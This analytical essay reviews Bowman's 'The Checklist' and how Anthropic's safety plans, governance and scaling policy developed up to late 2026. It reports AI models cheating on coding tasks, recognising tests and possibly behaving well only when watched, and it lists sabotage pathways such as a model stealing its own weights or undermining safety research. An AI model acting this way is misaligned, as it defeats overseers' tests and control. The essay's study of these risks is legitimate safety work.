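aysja objected to Bowman's priority of staying near the front of the field, partly because he never shows why safety work needs it. A company slightly behind its rivals could apparently still develop automated stress tests, study control or draft safety cases, and aysja understood that Anthropic had originally meant to stay behind. Elsewhere in *The Checklist*, Bowman gives a second reason, that a safe company at the frontier would set an example for its rivals. But he doesn't weigh either benefit against the harm of pushing the whole field to move faster. Another reader, who thought Anthropic was probably right to stay at the frontier, suggested that it decide in advance when it would give up its position to do more safety research.

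The other objection was that Anthropic's RSP fails the LeCun Test. aysja expected staff to keep finding reasons to continue, because Anthropic itself decides whether an alarm is false, the evidence will usually be ambiguous, and a long pause could destroy the company. The policy also depends on researchers trying hard to bring out a model's dangerous abilities before they conclude that it has none. Nick Joseph of Anthropic had said in an interview that this relies a lot on people acting in good faith.

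The point about effort is more damaging. If a sceptical manager kept dismissing alarms, outsiders could at least see this from the published amendments. They would have much more trouble seeing that the manager's staff had tested a model half-heartedly and never set off an alarm. A policy with that weakness could fail both halves of the LeCun Test.

Wei Dai named three larger omissions. The first was racing between developers, which Akash had also raised. Bowman asks Anthropic, his own company, to stay competitive and to be ready for a pause, but he doesn't explain what would stop it from cutting corners if its rivals didn't pause. The same worry appears in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reads the company's filing for a stock market listing as a claim that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to improve AI. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic would not slow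 down on its own.

The second omission was the aims of the people in charge. A system perfectly aligned in Bowman's narrow sense could still do great harm if the developer, or a government that took control of it, had bad aims. Wei Dai asked why anyone should assume these people would start out benevolent, or stay that way once they had immense power and very persuasive machines.

The third concern was philosophical error. People may have to settle hard questions about values very quickly, and a mistake could last. Bowman leaves the largest decisions to other institutions, but Wei Dai saw no discussion of whether they could handle them or how developers could help, for instance by making AI better at philosophy. The decision-making tools that Bowman wants would help somewhat, though a group that used them to reach agreement could still be wrong.

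### Who controls the board?

Bowman relies on Anthropic's board for an independent view of the company's plans. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter who had written several posts about the company's governance, called this misleading. In September 2024 the board consisted of two executives, an investor and one other person. One of the executives, chief executive Dario Amodei, was plainly involved in the plans. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could replace some directors, but its trustees had no expertise in AI safety.

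Another commenter defended Bowman's description, arguing that it was reasonable to plan for the board as it would be from November 2024, when the LTBT would have the right to choose three of five directors. However, the LTBT had been slow to use its rights. It gained the right to appoint its first director in autumn 2023 but did not do so until May 2024. It gained the right to appoint a second in July and had not yet used it. Shareholders also had some power over the trustees, on partly secret terms, if enough of them acted together. Greenblatt added that formal independence would achieve little unless most directors had well-developed views of their own on AI safety.

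loops (2026) wrote on LessWrong, in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, that the board had seven seats by October 2026. The LTBT could fill four but had left one vacant. The other three seats belonged to Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and an investors' representative. If the trust's three directors had disagreed with these three, the chief executive would have had the deciding vote.

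Later that month, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that under the proposed structure the LTBT elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own company stock. The seven co-founders share control of a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, and public investors get almost no control. The co-founders lose this power if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share.

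This should make the board more independent of shareholders who want quick profits. The filing offers less independence from the people who run the company, which is the kind Bowman needed. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the LTBT if the employees side with them. He also thought the LTBT still looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, much as Stein-Perlman had complained two years earlier.

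### How much to spend on AI welfare

Stein-Perlman also feared that Anthropic would devote too many resources to the welfare of its AI systems. He compared its attitude to buying carbon offsets, which lets a company feel blameless without doing the most good. He believed people at Anthropic would refuse to accept even a 1% or 5% chance that a release would cause suffering on the scale of millions of miserable human lives. He thought this reasoning was mistaken because the future could contain vastly more lives than that, so a welfare policy that made Anthropic even slightly less safe or less competitive could do more harm than it prevented. He did not object to measures that required few resources, and he acknowledged that Bowman himself warned against using too many.

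Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed that the company shouldn't accept a greater risk of permanent catastrophe for the sake of present-day AI welfare. But he thought safety and welfare were connected, because models learn from text about how people have treated earlier AI systems, so bad treatment now might make future models more dangerous. Stein-Perlman accepted the point but replied that the best measures for the long term might be quite different from those that help current models most.

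Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, objected to the calculation itself, arguing that only a very committed consequentialist would find it acceptable to risk torturing a million people. Kwa also thought a group could take a lesser goal seriously without losing sight of the main one, and gave the example of the saboteurs who sank a shipment of heavy water in 1944 to stop the Nazi nuclear programme. They tried to limit civilian deaths but went ahead, and 14 civilians died. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that anyone so averse to risking harm should have a bigger problem with Anthropic. He suspected that the company was already responsible for more than a million deaths, if possible deaths from its technology are multiplied by their probability.

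Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025, and in August it gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations. In November it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. These measures take few resources, so they are closer to the small steps that Stein-Perlman accepted than to the sacrifices he feared.

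## What became of the plan from late 2024 to 2026

### Catching misalignment by trial and error

Mowshowitz had complained that Bowman never explained how AI systems would solve alignment. Bowman gave part of an answer in April 2025 in *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog about how to make the first automated researchers trustworthy enough for the job. He thought AI might be able to do much of AI research within a couple of years, and he expected that nobody would understand alignment well enough by then to predict whether a given attempt would succeed. He therefore wanted developers to put most of their effort into noticing failed attempts and trying again, much as the bumpers in a bowling alley let a badly aimed ball reach the pins.

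The method is a loop:

1. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it, with existing methods, to be helpful, honest and harmless.
2. At several points they audit it in many ways at once. For instance, they examine its internal workings or prompt it in ways that take it out of its usual role as an assistant.
3. If they see a warning sign, they look for the approximate cause, perhaps by reading the training data or testing earlier versions of the model.
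4. They rewind the training to a point before the problem, change it and continue.
5. They repeat this until the warning signs stop. If the same failures keep coming back, they change plan and explain as well as they can why alignment looks so hard.
6. They release the model gradually and keep monitoring it. A serious warning sign takes them back to step 3.

Anthropic had already done this on a small scale. Partly trained versions of its Claude 3.7 model cheated on coding tasks, so the company adjusted the training. The fix only partly worked, and Bowman admits that the finished model still took similar shortcuts, which could make it frustrating to code with.

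Bowman assumes that ordinary training can go wrong but usually works well enough when done carefully, and that no proper theory of alignment will arrive in time. Above all, he assumes that developers can detect dangerous misalignment before it does irreversible harm. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which several independent methods uncovered important facts about a model's alignment, though under favourable conditions. He also points out that researchers had found essentially no naturally misaligned model that thorough testing would clearly have missed. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a model that successfully hid its aims would not be among the known cases.

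Each round of the loop discards models that fail the tests, so Bowman acknowledges that after enough rounds the remaining model may simply be good at passing them. He guessed that a developer with excellent versions of all the tests might safely repeat the loop thousands of times, while one with only two or three tests could go wrong after a few rounds. The method also becomes less reliable as models become substantially superhuman, because present training methods may stop working and the models may find ways round the tests that no human would think of.

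Bowman wanted to check the tests by having researchers who know all of them build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it to pass. In January 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment of this kind in "Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur", on its *Alignment Science Blog*. The main limitation is that the saboteur was overt, since a covert one would be harder to catch.

*The Checklist* had already accepted imperfect alignment in early TAI, and Bowman still tolerated mistakes, but he changed his account of how a developer would know that its model was safe. In 2024 he had hoped that interpretability and basic science would support strong assurances. Now he wrote that his approach "largely gives up" on highly confident, principled arguments for safety, and he relied on half a dozen tests, none of which would be good enough alone. He still left the alignment of superhuman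 systems to automated researchers, and offered no new way to reach the full solution that *The Checklist* demands.

### From safety case to risk report

The safety cases Anthropic published in November 2024 were sketches about hypothetical future models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, released on 28 October 2025, Bowman and three co-authors tried to write a complete case for a real model, Claude Opus 4, which was Anthropic's most capable model when they started. They did this as practice, since the RSP did not yet require such a document for Opus 4. The report covers only sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that could contribute to a later catastrophe.

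They had planned to make three separate arguments, each strong enough to stand if the others failed. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk he gave that November, explained why none of them worked:

- **The model is too weak to cause a catastrophe.** This was becoming doubtful. With nobody watching, current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things".
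- **The model has no wish to cause one.** Bowman found this almost convincing. He did not believe that current models had hidden malign intentions, but he couldn't rule out that some unusual situation would throw a model out of its normal character.
- **The developer would catch it in time.** Researchers knew roughly what good safeguards would look like, but no leading developer had built all of them. Privacy and slow response times were still serious obstacles.

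The team instead listed nine representative pathways to catastrophe, such as the model sabotaging safety research, stealing its own weights or interfering with government decisions. They defended a few dozen smaller claims about the model and its surroundings, then argued, in a couple of pages per pathway, that these claims together implied the risk was low.

The combination matters because the same evidence is stronger against some pathways than others. Anthropic (2025) found that Opus 4 often made clear mistakes on complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. In one test, the model had to do an innocent job while secretly doing a harmful one, and it could not avoid mentioning the secret job when it wrote out its reasoning. Such a model would struggle with a long covert plan but might still manage a single harmful act, so for pathways that required only one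 act, the team had to rely more on monitoring and on the details of the pathway. The team was also not very confident that its tests had brought out the model's full abilities.

They judged the risk to be very low but not negligible, and could not agree on a precise probability. They found it hardest to rule out that the model would leak company secrets to harm its developer, which was also the pathway furthest from direct catastrophe.

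The name "risk report" reflects that this was much weaker than the safety cases of other industries. Bowman explained that in those industries the term "safety case" often implies rigorous methods and decades of accident statistics, which AI safety lacks. The team also set no maximum level of risk in advance, so in the scheme of Buhl and colleagues the report had a scope, arguments and evidence, but no objective that the developer could fail to meet.

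Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR, a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of AI models, both reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report. Anthropic shared the redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Both groups agreed with the report's conclusion but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. METR also warned that its methods would not work against a developer who tried to game the review. Outside review of this kind would therefore do little to satisfy the LeCun Test, which concerns such a developer.

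The exercise supported Bowman's earlier idea that draft safety cases should guide research. It turned up a problem with file permissions, which two or three pathways depended on but nobody had been tracking, and it led Anthropic to change its training so that models' written reasoning would be easier to trust. In *The Checklist*, Bowman had wanted testing in the second chapter to be fast and largely automatic, but the exercise took about six months, mostly because the team had to ask hundreds of people what would happen if a model misbehaved. By the time the report appeared, Anthropic had released two newer models that the report did not cover.

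Anthropic promised in November 2025 to write similar reports for all models that advanced the frontier. When it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, it determined that the model had not crossed the threshold that would make a report compulsory. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

### A policy without a promise to pause

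Two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its RSP with version 3.0 and dropped the commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, including security at about RAND's SL4. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations unilaterally, as Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In place of the old commitment, it promised regular risk reports covering all its released models, a public roadmap of safety goals and more external review.

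Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argued that the old policy had worked well at ASL-3, where it got many teams to cooperate on stopping Anthropic's models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. He doubted they would have done so otherwise.

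Karnofsky, who was in charge of the policy, thought it had gone wrong at the next levels. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years they would have models whose weights needed protection from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. The staff could try measures that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement didn't come into force soon. Eighteen months earlier, Greenblatt had criticised Bowman for asking for too little security at this stage, but Karnofsky now thought that even protection against state attackers couldn't be achieved in time.

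Karnofsky also doubted that a pause by one company would help, because its rivals would continue and it would probably be unable to convince anyone that the danger was real. He described a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that its models are safe but can't show that they are dangerous either. Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Bowman had wanted tests that would convince outsiders when they indicated danger, but nobody had managed to build one for this risk.

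Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considered the change a broken promise, though he accepted that abandoning an unworkable promise openly was better than breaking it quietly. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, but its employees had told people for years that the RSP would make it stop, and some people had supported or joined the company partly for that reason. The previous version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival without adequate safeguards had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability. Mowshowitz read the new version as letting Anthropic reach that level first. In his view, the company now offered only statements of intent, and outsiders had to decide whether to trust its leaders.

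Mowshowitz also quotes a comment by Bowman. In it, Bowman agreed with another researcher that voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024 as first steps towards an international agreement, but that this hope was no longer plausible. "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point, which is sad," he wrote. He thought the new commitments still had some force, especially the promise of more transparency that third parties could verify. Habryka replied that a company cannot find out which firm commitments work by making some and then changing them.

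The new policy does less well on the first half of the LeCun Test, because a sceptical manager could weigh the costs and benefits and carry on. It may do better on the second half, because risk reports and dated goals give outsiders more to check than a promise to pause did, provided they can see the evidence. One goal was to build an internal method that found as many ways past Anthropic's weapons safeguards as all the participants in its public bug-hunting programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, though it judged the result itself.

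Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, when version 3.4 took effect. That version was still in force in November. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers, which addresses a small part of the complaint that the trust had no real role in safety decisions.

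### Has the second chapter begun?

Bowman's second chapter starts when the best models begin to qualify as TAI and greatly speed up research. He treated these as parts of one change, but by 2026 they were starting to happen separately. METR (2026) objected in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The company had surveyed employees about how they used its models, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to show much about the risk. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all the research itself.

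Anthropic's policy allows for both possibilities. A model meets its threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The doubling refers to the pace of progress, not to how much each researcher gets done.

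METR then examined the pace of research inside the company. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

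Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers move faster. For a smaller review in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR saw only Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it removed nothing. METR had much better access by November. Even so, this was only expert comment, and Bowman had thought the company should commit itself to independent judgement.

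On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold and did not seem close to replacing its research staff. The two statements are compatible, but the forecasts behind the filing are mostly secret, so readers can't judge how far off full automation is.

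AI was apparently speeding up research at Anthropic a great deal but was not close to replacing the researchers, so TAI in Bowman's sense had not arrived. However, the rapid research he expected to come with TAI had begun, and the preparations he wanted finished beforehand were already late.

Anthropic responded on 30 November. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that developers had to slow down, but still called a complete halt to AI development "infeasible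 and undesirable".

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought 14 days was absurdly little. If runaway self-improvement took six generations of models, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks. Parekh (2026) notes in an essay on the proposals that Amodei himself wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at serious cost. Six weeks is not very long, and investors did not seem to expect a serious cost, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day.

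The tests were becoming less reliable. While outside reviewers were still reading the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic noticed that its two newest models often recognised when they were being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

This threatens the plan in *Putting up Bumpers*, because a developer that keeps retraining until the warning signs stop may end up with a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test. But a model that often suspects a test may still be unable to tell tests from real work. If it suspects one just as often during ordinary work, it has the same reason to behave well there. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare how often a model suspects a test during tests and during real use, then check whether its behaviour changes when the suspicion goes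 away.
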